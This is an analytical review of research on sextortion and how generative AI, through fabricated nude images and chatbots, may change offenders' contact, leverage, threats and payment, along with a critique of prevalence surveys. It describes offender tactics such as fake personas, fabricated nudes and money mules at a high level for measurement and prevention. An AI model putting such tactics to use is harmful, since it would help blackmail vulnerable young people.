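# Measuring how generative AI changes sextortion

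## What sextortion is, in its main forms

Sextortion is blackmail in which an offender threatens to share real or fake sexual images of a person unless that person meets a demand. The demand may be for money, more images, a sexual act or a promise not to end a relationship. Europol, the European Union's police agency, breaks financial sextortion down into material the victim wants to keep private, a threat to expose it, and the payment the offender wants, according to *A web of deceit* (2024), a briefing from the international child-protection group WeProtect Global Alliance.

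Sextortion is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which covers creating, taking or sharing intimate images without consent, and threatening to share them. *Online sextortion*, a study of a decade of community reports, distinguishes it from the closely related "revenge porn" by the use of blackmail. Someone who posts images out of spite after a break-up isn't demanding anything in return, whereas sextortion involves a demand even if the images are never posted.

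Some child-protection bodies dislike the word "sextortion". ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025) recommend "sexual extortion of children", on the grounds that "sextortion" hides the sexual exploitation of a child and risks trivialising it. The British charity NSPCC, in *Why language matters* (2025), adds that the term covers sexual abuse, fraud and blackmail, and may make it harder for professionals to understand what has happened to a child. The term is still widely used, including by the organisations that collect much of the data.

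### Where researchers and hotlines draw the line

Definitions of sextortion almost always include a threat to distribute intimate material, but they differ on what the offender must want. *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, compared the definitions in 12 studies and found such a threat in all of them. Several require that the offender want money, images or sex, and two also include threats made for revenge or humiliation.

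Surveys often measure sextortion more loosely than they define it. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* describes sextortion as a threat made to obtain something, but counts everyone who answered yes to a single question about threatened sharing. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024), a survey of 16,693 people in ten countries, also measured only the threat. This approach makes some sense, because a short question is easier to answer and a former partner may never say what he wants. But the resulting figure combines blackmail with threats meant only to intimidate.

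Definitions also differ on fake images, and this is probably the difference that matters most for measuring what AI has changed. A survey that covers only pictures the victim sent or somebody took will miss a shift to fabricated ones. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey by the US child-safety non-profit Thorn, includes images that other people might merely believe show the victim. That choice matters even without AI, since 23% of the 285 victims in the survey said the offender had passed off someone else's photo as theirs, while 13% reported an AI-made fake. *A Voice for Families* (2026), from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), uses a still looser definition. It describes blackmail that "often" uses explicit images, which leaves room for threats with no image behind them.

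Age limits on sextortion victims mostly depend on an organisation's remit. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the hotline through which companies and the public report child sexual exploitation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that gets abuse imagery taken down, acts on sextortion cases only when the victim is a child, according to its *Sexually Coerced Extortion*. Neither organisation's remit covers an 18-year-old victim. Yet most people who report sextortion to Australia's online safety regulator are men aged 18 to 24, according to *Sextortion*, Ray and Henry's (2024) review of 24 studies of young people and adults.

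### Who offends, and what they want

In financial sextortion, a stranger demands money, gift cards or something else of value. The offender typically poses online as a girl, obtains a nude image and starts making demands within minutes or hours. The targets are mainly teenage boys and young men. ECPAT notes that such offenders may have no sexual interest in the victim. WeProtect Global Alliance describes teams of men and women, many of them in West Africa and the Philippines, and singles out the "Yahoo Boys", a loose subculture of online fraudsters in Nigeria and its neighbours. Frontline's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), made with the Associated Press, traced one boy's blackmailer, a student in his early twenties, to Lagos. The blackmail had continued after the boy said he had paid $500.

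Other offenders want more sexual images, or sexual acts on camera or in person. Police and child-protection groups were concerned about this form before the financial one, and demands for images were still the most common kind in Thorn's survey, at 39% of victims compared with 22% for money. Adults demanded images more often than minors did. ECPAT describes offenders who approach the victim slowly, sometimes over months, then abruptly start making threats once the victim has sent a first image. Girls are targeted more often. Sexual and financial motives can overlap, because IWF analysts also find offenders who ask the victim for no money and then sell the coerced images to others.

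Other offenders know the victim in person, as partners, former partners, friends or classmates. Ray and Henry describe how an abusive partner may use an image to stop the victim from leaving, seeking custody of children or applying for a court order. Among teenagers, the demand is often to stay in a relationship or return to it. About a third of the victims in Thorn's survey knew the offender offline, and these offenders were much more likely to act on their threats. Of their victims, 33% knew of a threat being carried out, compared with 8% of victims who knew the offender only online. In one US school survey that Wolbers and colleagues reviewed, 44% of sextortion victims said they had also sextorted someone else.

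A smaller number of cases involve groups that coerce children into hurting themselves or abusing others. NCMEC classifies these cases as "sadistic online exploitation", and the IWF refers to "Com groups". The main aim seems to be control and humiliation, though the images may also be shared or sold. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says these cases make up a small share of all reports and attributes much of their recent growth to better reporting by companies. Demands for self-harm also come from outside organised groups. Nearly one in ten victims in Thorn's research had faced such a demand, more often from another minor than from an adult.

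The crudest form is a mass email that falsely claims the sender has recorded each recipient on a pornographic site and asks for payment. No image exists, so whether this counts as sextortion depends on the definition. Generative AI makes such bluffs more plausible, even if the sender never uses it. WeProtect Global Alliance presents one CyberTipline report as a case of AI-made imagery, but in the message it quotes, the blackmailer only claims to have made a video. A count of "AI-related" threats will include such claims along with cases where imagery was actually fabricated.

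### From girls and images to boys and money

Research on sextortion is recent. Wolbers and colleagues searched for studies of harm to minors going back to 2003 and found none published before 2016. The early studies mainly described girls pressed for more images by offenders they often knew. Partners accounted for 64% of cases in one 2016 study and 32% in another, which suggests that sampling and wording affect the results considerably. Demands for money were rare. In a 2018 paper, only 4% of victims under 18 had received one.

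Thorn dates the surge in financial sextortion to around late 2021. NCMEC's *Behind the Scenes* (2024) recounts how hotline staff compared notes in early 2022 and realised they were all hearing from frightened boys being blackmailed for cash by strangers. At the end of 2022, the FBI issued a national alert. NewsNation's *FBI reports 'explosion' of boys being extorted online* gave a figure of at least 3,000 victims, after a tenfold rise in reports in a year. The Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group cited by WeProtect Global Alliance, attributes the growth to Yahoo Boys taking up the tactic.

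The wave was already growing fast when easy-to-use image generators and chatbots reached the general public in the second half of 2022. Cruder nudification services existed earlier, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they started the wave.

The financial form has not replaced the others. It makes up most of the sextortion reported to NCMEC, with more than 50,000 of some 80,000 reports in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026), but only about a fifth of victims in Thorn's survey had faced a demand for money. The difference is probably partly due to which victims come forward. Ray and Henry list the wish to protect a known offender, such as a partner, among the reasons victims stay silent.

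### What it does to victims

Wolbers and colleagues screened 1,738 records and included 12 studies, eight of them American. The harms reported most often were psychological: fear, shame, anxiety, depression and helplessness. In the two studies that reported it, about a third of victims had sought medical or mental health care. Roughly one in eight had missed school or changed schools, and one in ten had moved home. In one survey, 46% had lost a friend or a family relationship.

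In one study, more than a quarter of victims received threats for over six months, and the threats stopped within a week for only 17%. In an earlier Thorn survey, threats continued for 64% of victims who complied. Some victims reported that police had considered action against them over images of themselves, which gives teenagers a reason not to tell anyone.

These findings establish that the harm is real and varied, but they are weaker evidence of how common each harm is. The reviewers could not pool the results, because the studies measured different things differently, and some relied on news articles or on school counsellors speaking for victims. Two of the 12 studies almost certainly analyse the same survey, with 1,631 and 1,628 respondents of the same ages. The larger problem is that most of the victim surveys predate the wave of financial sextortion, so the months of threats they report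 are more typical of partners and sexual predators than of a stranger demanding $500 that night. Only one source dealt solely with the financial form, a 2022 guide from Australia's financial intelligence agency, which found that young victims usually paid between $50 and $1,500.

Suicide is the gravest harm of sextortion, and many of these suicides follow the financial form. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after financial sextortion. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst cited by Frontline, counts more than 60 such deaths worldwide among people under 18 since the end of 2021. Both numbers are best read as minimums. NCMEC thinks its own count is too low, because the reason for a suicide is not always apparent and many of these deaths came within hours of the first contact. That short interval also makes the link to sextortion hard to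 dismiss in individual cases.

The count does not give a rate, because the number of boys targeted is unknown. It is also a poor guide to trends. NCMEC's total was "more than 20" in December 2024, and this running total rises both when more children die and when investigators connect an older death to blackmail. The total does not show whether AI played any part.

Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* reports on a 2025 survey of 3,500 American teenagers. Those who had experienced sextortion were nine times as likely as the rest to have seriously thought about suicide, and more than nineteen times as likely to have attempted it. The researchers call sextortion a potent risk factor. It may well be, but one survey cannot show whether the sextortion came before the suicidal thoughts and attempts, and teenagers already in distress may be easier to exploit. Ratios this large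 should also be read with some caution, because a few respondents who tick every box as a joke can inflate the link between two rare answers.

### Two kinds of AI, and the idea of uplift

Two kinds of generative AI could be used in sextortion. An image generator learns from very large numbers of pictures and can produce a new image from a written description or alter an existing one. A nudification tool is a service that uses this ability to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The body it shows is invented but plausible, which may be enough for a blackmailer. The IWF has observed that reports of such fakes "seem to be closely linked" with reports of financial sextortion (The Star, *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail*, 2025). Classmates also use these tools to humiliate one another, which is image-based sexual abuse but becomes sextortion only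 if someone adds a threat.

A conversational agent is an AI system that carries on a written or spoken exchange over many turns. It bases each reply on the conversation so far, and can keep up a tone, a language and an invented character. In sextortion, the worry is more about its use to approach and then pressure victims than about images. In June 2024, WeProtect Global Alliance listed the main uses of generative AI in financial sextortion as fake nudes and more convincing fake identities, which both rely on pictures, and did not mention conversation in that list.

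An offender's use of AI does not show that it helped him much. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities therefore ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. The baseline is what the same person would achieve without the system. If people complete a task 30% of the time with a chatbot and 25% without one, the uplift is five percentage points.

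Most of the difficulty in measuring AI's effect lies in choosing the baseline. A blackmailer who writes poor English can already use free translation software or get help from other offenders he knows. One who has no image of his target can bluff or pass off a stranger's photo as the target's. Comparing an offender who uses AI with one who has none of these options would overstate AI's effect. The baseline also differs between offenders, so a system that helps an experienced fraudster only a little might greatly help a teenager with a grudge against a classmate.

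## Theory: which steps of the crime generative AI could change

Generative AI could make one part of sextortion much easier and leave another unchanged. Criminologists use crime script analysis to list the steps an offender takes, from preparation to exit. A widely used version by the criminologist Cornish has nine scenes. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) applied it to a fraud that uses sexual images to simulate online encounters. *Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers* (O'Malley, Holt and colleagues, 2023) used news reports and court documents about adults who coerced children into producing sexual images, and found five stages: preparation, entry, instrumental actions, the crime itself and exit.

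Sextortion can be divided into six steps to see where AI might matter. The offender contacts a target, wins some trust, obtains an image to use as leverage, and makes a threat. The target then complies or refuses, and in financial sextortion any payment must reach the offender. Real cases don't always follow this sequence. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, reviewed 50 studies of romance scams and concluded that scammers often return to earlier steps or adapt them, depending on how the victim responds. A former partner may go straight to the threat because he already has the victim's trust and perhaps an image.

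### Contact and trust

In financial sextortion, contact usually comes from a fake or hacked social media account, according to a notice to banks from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency (FinCEN, 2025). AI can make the person behind the account seem more real. *Swipe right for sextortion* (eSafety, 2026), a warning from Australia's online safety regulator, describes offenders who use AI to invent attractive characters and remove the language mistakes that used to give them away. The website Policing Insight adds that AI can write in other languages, tailor messages to a particular victim and run many conversations at once. Neither eSafety nor Policing Insight gives figures. If they are right, AI reduces the effort and skill needed to approach a target and lets one offender handle more targets. The offender still needs accounts that platforms don't shut down and targets who answer strangers.

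Generative AI could save a lot of labour in some kinds of fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) drew on interviews about compounds where low-level workers contact victims and build trust through fake romances, before managers exploit the victims financially. These low-level workers do 87% of the labour. Automation would save less labour per victim in financial sextortion, because the crime moves so quickly. Offenders who spend months grooming a child for images have more to gain from it.

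Cheaper conversations can also make it worthwhile to approach people who are less likely to pay. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, pointed out that fraudsters lose time to false positives, people who engage with them but never pay. When fewer people would pay, a fraudster can profitably pursue a smaller fraction of those who would. In a simplified version, pursuing a target is worthwhile only if the chance of payment times the amount exceeds the cost of the attempt. As an invented example, if a conversation costs an offender $5 of his time and a successful one brings in $50, he needs more than one target in ten to pay. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, he needs more than one in a hundred. This effect should be strongest where payments are small, and FinCEN reports that minors typically pay $10 to $50, compared with $500 to $2,500 for adults.

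Online fraudsters' experience suggests some limits to this. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analysed discussions of AI in more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Users were trying AI in romance fraud, both to talk to more people at once and to make conversations more convincing. But they also complained that potential victims had become warier of automated messages, and some thought that real human contact had become more valuable. Few seemed to earn a sustainable income this way. An offender who contacts twice as many people therefore won't necessarily get twice as many replies, particularly if his competitors have the same tools. However, these were low-level forums, and Hughes and colleagues note that their data reveal little directly about more professional operations.

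### Leverage without a real image

The clearest argument that AI transforms the crime concerns leverage. According to *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026), sextortion before generative AI had two phases. The offender first obtained an intimate image through an exchange with the victim, then demanded money. In the paper's example, two people meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging service and swap explicit pictures, and then one blackmails the other. The example follows *Online sextortion*, in which most victims reported contact on at least two platforms.

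With generative AI, they argue, the offender needs only an ordinary photo of the victim and a way to reach them. He can skip the first phase and open with the threat. Before that, he deals with an AI service instead of the victim.

Shorter contact gives the offender fewer chances to accidentally reveal who he is. If he uses one platform instead of two or three, investigators also have fewer registration records to compare. Creating the fake leaves new traces, such as software on his device or payment records at an AI service, but investigators can mostly reach these only once they have a suspect. Wyss and colleagues conclude that AI makes offenders harder to find and that, to their knowledge, the demand for payment is "not affected".

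This position paper bases its argument on four scenarios, one about sextortion. The scenarios draw on earlier research and reported cases, but they can only show that an offender could work this way, not how many do or how often it succeeds.

Some offenders who use fabricated images still go through the first phase. C.A. Goldberg's *PSA Breaking News New AI Sextortion Scam*, a warning from an American law firm that represents victims, describes an offender who starts a friendly conversation, moves it to a second platform and only then produces a fake nude, to get real explicit content as well as money. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) also reports that offenders use synthetic images to coerce minors into making real ones. In such cases contact may last as long as before, and the offender uses the fake to obtain leverage rather than as a replacement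 for it. The same paper adds that some offenders only threaten to create a fake.

The sextortion scenario also leaves out conversation. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023), a classification of the privacy risks of AI, distinguishes fake content that could be used for blackmail from conversational agents that could gain people's trust and lead them to share sensitive information. The distinction matters because a conversational agent makes trust easier to build, while a fabricated image makes it less necessary. Both uses were predictions at the time, as the researchers had found no relevant incident of blackmail in their dataset.

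### Threat and compliance

Making a threat took little effort even before generative AI. The best evidence comes from mass-email bluffs. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) examined 4.3 million of these emails and traced payments to the Bitcoin addresses they contained. Over 11 months, the addresses received about 2,250 to 2,350 likely payments worth at least $1.3 million. The senders had no images and held no conversations. They also wrote in about a dozen languages, years before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that language used to confine blackmailers to a few countries.

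Those figures don't give a success rate, because a spam filter had caught all the emails in the sample. The payments must have come from people who received other copies, and nobody knows how many copies there were. Still, the study shows that offenders could threaten millions of people at little cost without generative AI. They lacked a convincing threat, and a fabricated image might supply one.

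Whether a fake nude works for blackmail depends on how people react to it. A target who never sent a nude knows that the picture is fake and may feel able to ignore the threat or tell a parent. Wider awareness of AI fakes might even help people whose images are real, because they can plausibly claim they are fake. But the threat depends on what other people will believe. Thorn's *Will I be believed?* describes a boy who pays because a fake looks so real that he fears his parents won't believe him, and who then faces larger demands. Policing Insight also says that victims can feel fear and humiliation whether an image is real or not.

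Nobody yet knows the net result of these effects, because research on the question has barely begun. Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, note a lack of work on how such images affect victims. A fake image probably compels a smaller share of people to comply than a real one would, but the total could still be large if an offender can threaten everyone whose photo he finds.

### Payment and the risk of being caught

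Collecting the money is a separate problem. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), an Australian review of crime scripts for online fraud, found that all the scripts involved money mules, people who move stolen funds for offenders. FinCEN reports that mules in sextortion schemes typically keep 20%. An image generator doesn't reduce that fee or make banks less likely to treat the transfers as suspicious.

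Research on other kinds of fraud gives Wyss and colleagues some support. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments on a darknet forum for AI-related terms. Only 8 of the 1,102 items that mentioned AI came from the communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money. Those communities produced nearly 5% of all content, so at the forum's average rate they would have had about 50 mentions. The laundering community first mentioned AI in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is indirect, since people may use tools they don't discuss and the forum is not about sextortion. Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if AI finds substantial practical use in this kind of fraud, it will appear in laundering first.

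The payment trail also weakens the argument about lost traces, because an offender who demands money has to tell the victim where to send it, however short their contact. FinCEN issued its notice largely to help banks spot such payments. The loss of traces should matter more when the offender wants images or obedience, although those demands tend to require further contact, which leaves more traces.

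The risk of being caught was probably already low. FinCEN reports that Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, received 8,483 sextortion tips between October 2021 and July 2025, and that these led to 232 arrests. Several tips may concern one offender, so dividing arrests by tips doesn't give an arrest rate, but the figures suggest that many offenders faced little risk of arrest even when they left a long trail of messages.

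### A formula for the number of people harmed

A simple formula connects the steps:

**people harmed = people approached × share who reply × share over whom leverage is gained × share who comply**

In an invented example, an offender approaches 10,000 people and 500 (5%) reply. Of those, 20% send an image, so he can threaten 100 people. If 30% of them pay, he has 30 paying victims.

Now suppose he fabricates images instead. He no longer needs a reply or a real picture, so he could threaten all 10,000 people. Suppose also that the fakes are so much less effective that the number who pay is still 30. For the comparison of distress in the table, suppose that the threat seriously distresses 80% of people whose real images he holds and 10% of those who receive a fake. These percentages are invented too.

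| Invented example | Real images | Fabricated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| People approached | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People threatened | 100 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 30 | 30 |
| Share of threatened people who pay | 30% | 0.3% |
| People seriously distressed | 80 | 1,000 |

AI has increased sextortion threats a hundredfold and cases of serious distress more than twelvefold, but it has not changed the number of payments. The formula counts only people who comply as harmed, which is too narrow for a crime that can drive someone to suicide before they pay anything. Leaving off its last term gives the number of people threatened, which is often the better measure.

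A conversational agent would produce a different pattern. Suppose it lets the offender approach 20,000 people, but warier targets bring the reply rate down to 4%. With the other shares unchanged, he threatens 160 people and 48 pay. Threats and payments both rise by 60%, whereas with fabricated images they diverged. Threats growing faster than payments would therefore point towards fabricated images, though more bluffs without any image would have the same effect.

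The real values of these shares are mostly unknown. In one American case that FinCEN describes, prosecutors allege that a group tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of potential victims and obtained about $1.9 million through payment apps. That is 28% of the money demanded, but it is a poor guide to the share of people who paid, because offenders often settle for less than they first ask and then come back for more. The shares also affect one another. An offender who approaches people less selectively will probably get fewer replies and less compliance, so multiplying the number of approaches while holding the shares fixed overstates AI's effect.

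### Substitution and addition

Even with a correct count of AI-assisted cases, we still wouldn't know how many of them AI had caused. Some cases are substitution, where the offender uses AI in place of a method that would have worked anyway. For example, a fluent scammer who has a chatbot write his messages may reach the same victims. Other cases are addition, where AI leads to a victim who would otherwise have escaped or an offender who would otherwise not have offended. A boy who would never send a nude to a stranger is a new victim if someone fabricates one and threatens him. A teenager with no editing skills who blackmails a classmate with a fake may be a new offender.

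Crime scripts help explain why substitution is easy to miss. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan use the term "equifinal actions" for different ways of achieving the same goal within a scene. An offender can gain leverage with a fabricated image, a coaxed picture, a borrowed one or a bluff, so the baseline for fabrication is the other three. Researchers who study openly available AI models use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this concept to an earlier study of non-consensual intimate imagery. That study had documented tens of millions of visitors to sites offering such images and linked growing use to open models, but it had not compared the risk with that of older tools such as Photoshop.

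The same gap affects the wider evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the use of AI for blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. Substitution and addition should nevertheless leave different marks in good data:

| What to measure | Mostly substitution | Mostly addition |
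|---|---|---|
| All victims, in repeated surveys with the same questions | The total follows its earlier trend while AI's share grows | The total rises above its earlier trend |
| Victims of older methods | Their number falls as AI cases increase | Their number holds steady as AI cases increase |
| Who the victims are | Much the same people as before | More people who never replied to a stranger or sent an image |
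| Who the offenders are | Established offenders with new tools | More first-time offenders, including classmates |

The wave of financial sextortion began before easy-to-use AI tools, so a rise in cases since 2022 isn't enough to show that AI added any. The rise would have to exceed the growth that would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe that growth directly. It would help to compare places or groups that gained access to a tool at different times, or to check whether cases fell after a popular service closed.

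Changes in reporting could also be mistaken for changes in victimisation. Someone who never sent an image may feel less ashamed and be more willing to contact a hotline, so reports would rise faster than victimisation. Or they may dismiss the threat and tell nobody. Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid part of this problem, but they depend on what victims can know. Victims can often recognise a fake image because they know the event never happened. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages, especially now that clumsy language no longer gives scammers away. Most data will therefore cover fabricated images better than chatbots, even if chatbots turn out to matter more.

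Substitution can also lead to additional victims over time. If Wyss and colleagues are right about traces, an offender who switches to fabricated images might gain no extra victims this month but stay free to blackmail people for another year. Researchers could test this with police records by comparing how often investigators identify a suspect in cases with fabricated and real images, separately for financial and other demands. A lower rate for fabricated images, among cases with similar demands and police effort, would support their argument even if the number of new victims had not yet risen.

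## Surveys: how common sextortion is and who is targeted

Surveys can reach victims who never told anyone, so they are the best way to check whether a rise in reports reflects a rise in sextortion. Researchers can also use them to ask directly about fake images. But published estimates of the share of people who have ever experienced sextortion range from under 4% to 24%, and much of the difference comes from whom researchers asked and how they worded the question.

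### The main estimates

Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, used the strictest wording, which required both a demand and a threat. In mid-2024 they asked 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 whether anyone had ever demanded something from them, such as money or photos, and threatened to share an intimate image if they refused. Of these, 220 (11.3%) said yes. The respondents came from commercial panels, whose members are rewarded for answering surveys, and about 24% of those eligible completed this one. The researchers warn against generalising from this sample, but also suggest that the rate among all Australians of this age is probably similar. The warning seems better founded, because nobody knows whether victims are more or less likely than others to join a panel and finish a survey about sextortion.

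Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. It asked whether anyone had threatened to share a sexual image of them "in order to make you do something", and specified that the image could be "real or fake". Overall, 24% said this had happened before they turned 18, including 20% of 13- to 17-year-olds and 31% of 18- to 20-year-olds. The older group had more years of childhood to report on, but recruitment may also have contributed to the gap. Thorn recruited minors through parents or other caregivers, who had to consent, while young adults signed up for themselves. Some minors may have answered no because they worried that a parent would see their answers.

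Henry and Umbach ran the largest survey, of 16,693 adults in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries. They found that 14.5% had experienced a threat to share a nude or sexual image of them, and 4.8% admitted making such a threat. According to Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, members of the polling firm YouGov's panels answered in mid-2023 whether anyone had threatened to post, send or show such an image since they turned 18. The question didn't mention a demand. Google employs Umbach and funded the research, according to a university press release by Zheng, *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*. Because the survey covers respondents' whole adult lives up to 2023, it is more useful as an early baseline than as a measure of what AI has done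 since, though a 2026 article on Policing Insight still describes it as recent.

Dutch estimates are much lower. In *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support*, Pijlman (2026) surveyed 4,862 people aged 16 to 97 and found that 3.6% had ever experienced sextortion. This figure includes some mass-email bluffs. In a follow-up questionnaire with 83 victims, 28.4% said the images did not exist, which Pijlman's Dutch summary attributes mainly to spam. A 27-year-old man, for example, described an email demanding bitcoin for a film of him that had never been made. The same summary cites a figure of 5% for people aged 12 to 25, from Ipsos I&O's survey of online sexual abuse and harassment among young people, *Online seksueel misbruik en online seksuele intimidatie onder jongeren* (2025).

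| Respondents | When | What counted as sextortion | Ever experienced it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1,953 Australians aged 16–18 | Mid-2024 | A threat to share an image, with a demand | 11.3% |
| 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Autumn 2024 | A threat before age 18, meant to make the person do something; image real or fake | 24% |
| 16,693 adults in ten countries | Mid-2023 | Any threat to share an image since age 18 | 14.5% |
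| 4,862 Dutch people aged 16–97 | Published 2026 | A threat meant to force the person to do something; some answers concerned spam | 3.6% |

The definitions alone can't explain this spread. Thorn's question and the Australian one both require the offender to want something, yet Thorn's figure is twice as high, even though many of its respondents were younger and had less time to become victims. The words "real or fake" may have prompted some people to mention threats they would otherwise have left out. "Make you do something" is also broader than "demanded something from you", particularly for a teenager whose boyfriend threatened to share a picture if she left him.

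### Age, gender and other differences

Most young victims first experience sextortion in their mid-teens. In the Australian survey, the most common ages were 15 and 16, and 9% of victims were under 13. Victims in Thorn's survey were somewhat younger, with 53% aged 13 to 15 at the first incident and about one in six aged 12 or younger. But many of Thorn's respondents were still children, and a 14-year-old can't report something that will happen at 17. Respondents aged 18 to 20 give a better picture because they can report on their whole childhood. Among victims in that group, 45% were 13 to 15 at the first incident and 43% were 16 or 17. Older teenagers therefore face about as much risk as younger ones, or more, since the 43% covers two years of age and the 45% covers three.

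Boys and girls report similar rates overall. In Australia, 12.1% of young women and 10.1% of young men had experienced sextortion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thorn found almost no difference among teenagers, but among 18- to 20-year-olds the rate was 36% for women and 24% for men. In the ten-country survey, the rate was slightly higher for men (15.7%) than for women (13.4%), according to the news site Refractor. In South Korea, however, women were about twice as likely as men to report a threat. In the hotline data, by contrast with all these surveys, boys make up the large majority.

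The similar totals conceal different crimes:

| Demand, as a share of victims | Australia: men | Australia: women | Thorn: men and boys | Thorn: women and girls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Money (in Australia, also gift cards and other valuables) | 79% | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| More sexual images | 18% | 60% | 29% | 43% |

The pattern is the same in both countries, although demands for money were far more common in Australia. In Thorn's survey, victims who were 16 or 17 at the time were the most likely to face a demand for money (29%), while those aged 13 to 15 were the most likely to face a demand for images (46%).

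Among the Australian victims, 41.5% of the men but only 19.1% of the women had experienced sextortion in the previous 12 months, or about 4.2% of all the young men surveyed and 2.3% of all the young women. Although slightly more women had ever experienced it, men were nearly twice as likely to have experienced it in the past year. This fits the growth of financial sextortion aimed at boys. It could also partly reflect age, because the women's first incident came earlier on average, at age 14.6 compared with 15.4 for the men.

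Sexual minorities report more sextortion than other respondents in Thorn's survey, the ten-country survey and the Australian one. Thorn found rates of 36% among LGBTQ+ teenagers and 18% among other teenagers, although only 77 respondents were LGBTQ+. Refractor reports rates of 26.6% and 12.8% for adults in the ten countries. The Australian gap was smaller, at 16.0% for young people who did not identify as heterosexual and 10.4% for those who did. One possible reason is that an offender can also threaten to reveal someone's sexuality, according to the researchers' university, as reported by the news platform Nordot. In Thorn's survey, 44% of LGBTQ+ victims faced demands for images and 18% faced demands for money. Demands that victims hurt themselves were made to 18% of LGBTQ+ victims and 6% of other victims.

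Among young Australians, 18.7% of those with a long-term health condition reported sextortion, compared with 9.1% of others. The category covers any condition that lasts six months or more, so it is broader than disability. If it includes depression or anxiety, some respondents may have become ill because of the sextortion. Offenders may also seek out isolated teenagers, or those teenagers may spend more time online. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

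### People who admit making threats

Unusually, the ten-country survey asked people whether they had made such threats themselves. Refractor reports that 7.0% of men and 4.9% of women said they had, making men 1.43 times as likely as women to say so. Both percentages are higher than the overall 4.8%, so they probably use a different weighting or contain an error, and the ratio is safer to rely on than the percentages.

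According to Nordot, 85.2% of these self-reported offenders had also experienced a threat. Given the overall rates, this means more than a quarter of victims had threatened someone else. Henry suggests that some people retaliate, which is plausible between partners who hold images of each other. Careless respondents who ticked yes to everything could also account for part of the overlap. YouGov removed bots and people who rushed through the survey, but the offender group is small (4.8%), so any remaining careless answers could affect the overlap.

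This kind of survey will miss most organised offenders. YouGov did not survey anyone in Nigeria or the Philippines, and professional blackmailers are unlikely to admit their crimes to a polling firm. The 4.8% therefore mainly reflects threats between people who know each other. Victims' accounts help to fill the gap, at least for image abuse in general. *Youth produced images are majority child sexual abuse materials categories*, based on an American survey of people aged 18 to 28, found that 86% of 3,254 episodes that happened before respondents turned 18 involved youth-produced images. Victims identified another young person as the perpetrator in 30% of episodes and an adult in 29%, and could not identify anyone in the rest. Of the adult perpetrators, 59% were people the victim knew offline.

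Research on offenders who use AI is new. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, studied people in three regions who made or viewed sexual fakes. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports that offenders often regarded what they had done as a joke. If so, many may not think of it as abuse, and a survey question that uses the word "abuse" would miss them. Someone who makes a fake as a joke may also never threaten anybody, so the number of people who make fakes doesn't measure the number of blackmailers.

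### Why the surveys don't show a trend

Thorn's surveys show the most striking apparent increase. In 2023, 6% of 1,040 minors reported sextortion. A year later, 20% of teenagers did. Thorn thinks that sextortion has grown, but says that the margin of error and the position of the question may also account for part of the increase. The question came at the end of the 2023 questionnaire and near the start of the 2024 one. By the end of a long survey, people may be tired, or may think of sextortion more narrowly because of their earlier answers.

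The margin of error explains very little of the rise from 6% to 20%. If chance were the only source of error, the values reasonably compatible with each result (rough 95% intervals) would be about 5 to 7% for 2023 and 17 to 23% for 2024. Age probably explains more, although Thorn doesn't list it as a cause. The 2023 survey covered ages 9 to 17, whereas the 20% is for ages 13 to 17. Suppose that each age was equally represented in 2023 and that no child under 13 had experienced sextortion. Then 6% of the whole sample would be about 11% of the teenagers, so age could account for up to five of the 14 percentage points. The rate would still have nearly doubled within a year, and the surveys can't show how much of that increase is due to the position of the question.

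Thorn also cites the Australian and ten-country results as support for an increase. Wolbers and colleagues compare their 11.3% with earlier American estimates of 3.5 to 5% and suggest that sextortion may have risen substantially. Comparing different surveys in this way can just as easily suggest a fall. In the ten-country survey, 15.0% of Dutch respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Pijlman, publishing three years later, found 6%. Such abuse in the Netherlands is unlikely to have fallen by more than half, and differences in method could explain the gap. Pijlman's respondents were older than the population, and her questions differed. She also used a panel recruited from a random sample of households, whereas YouGov's panel members volunteer.

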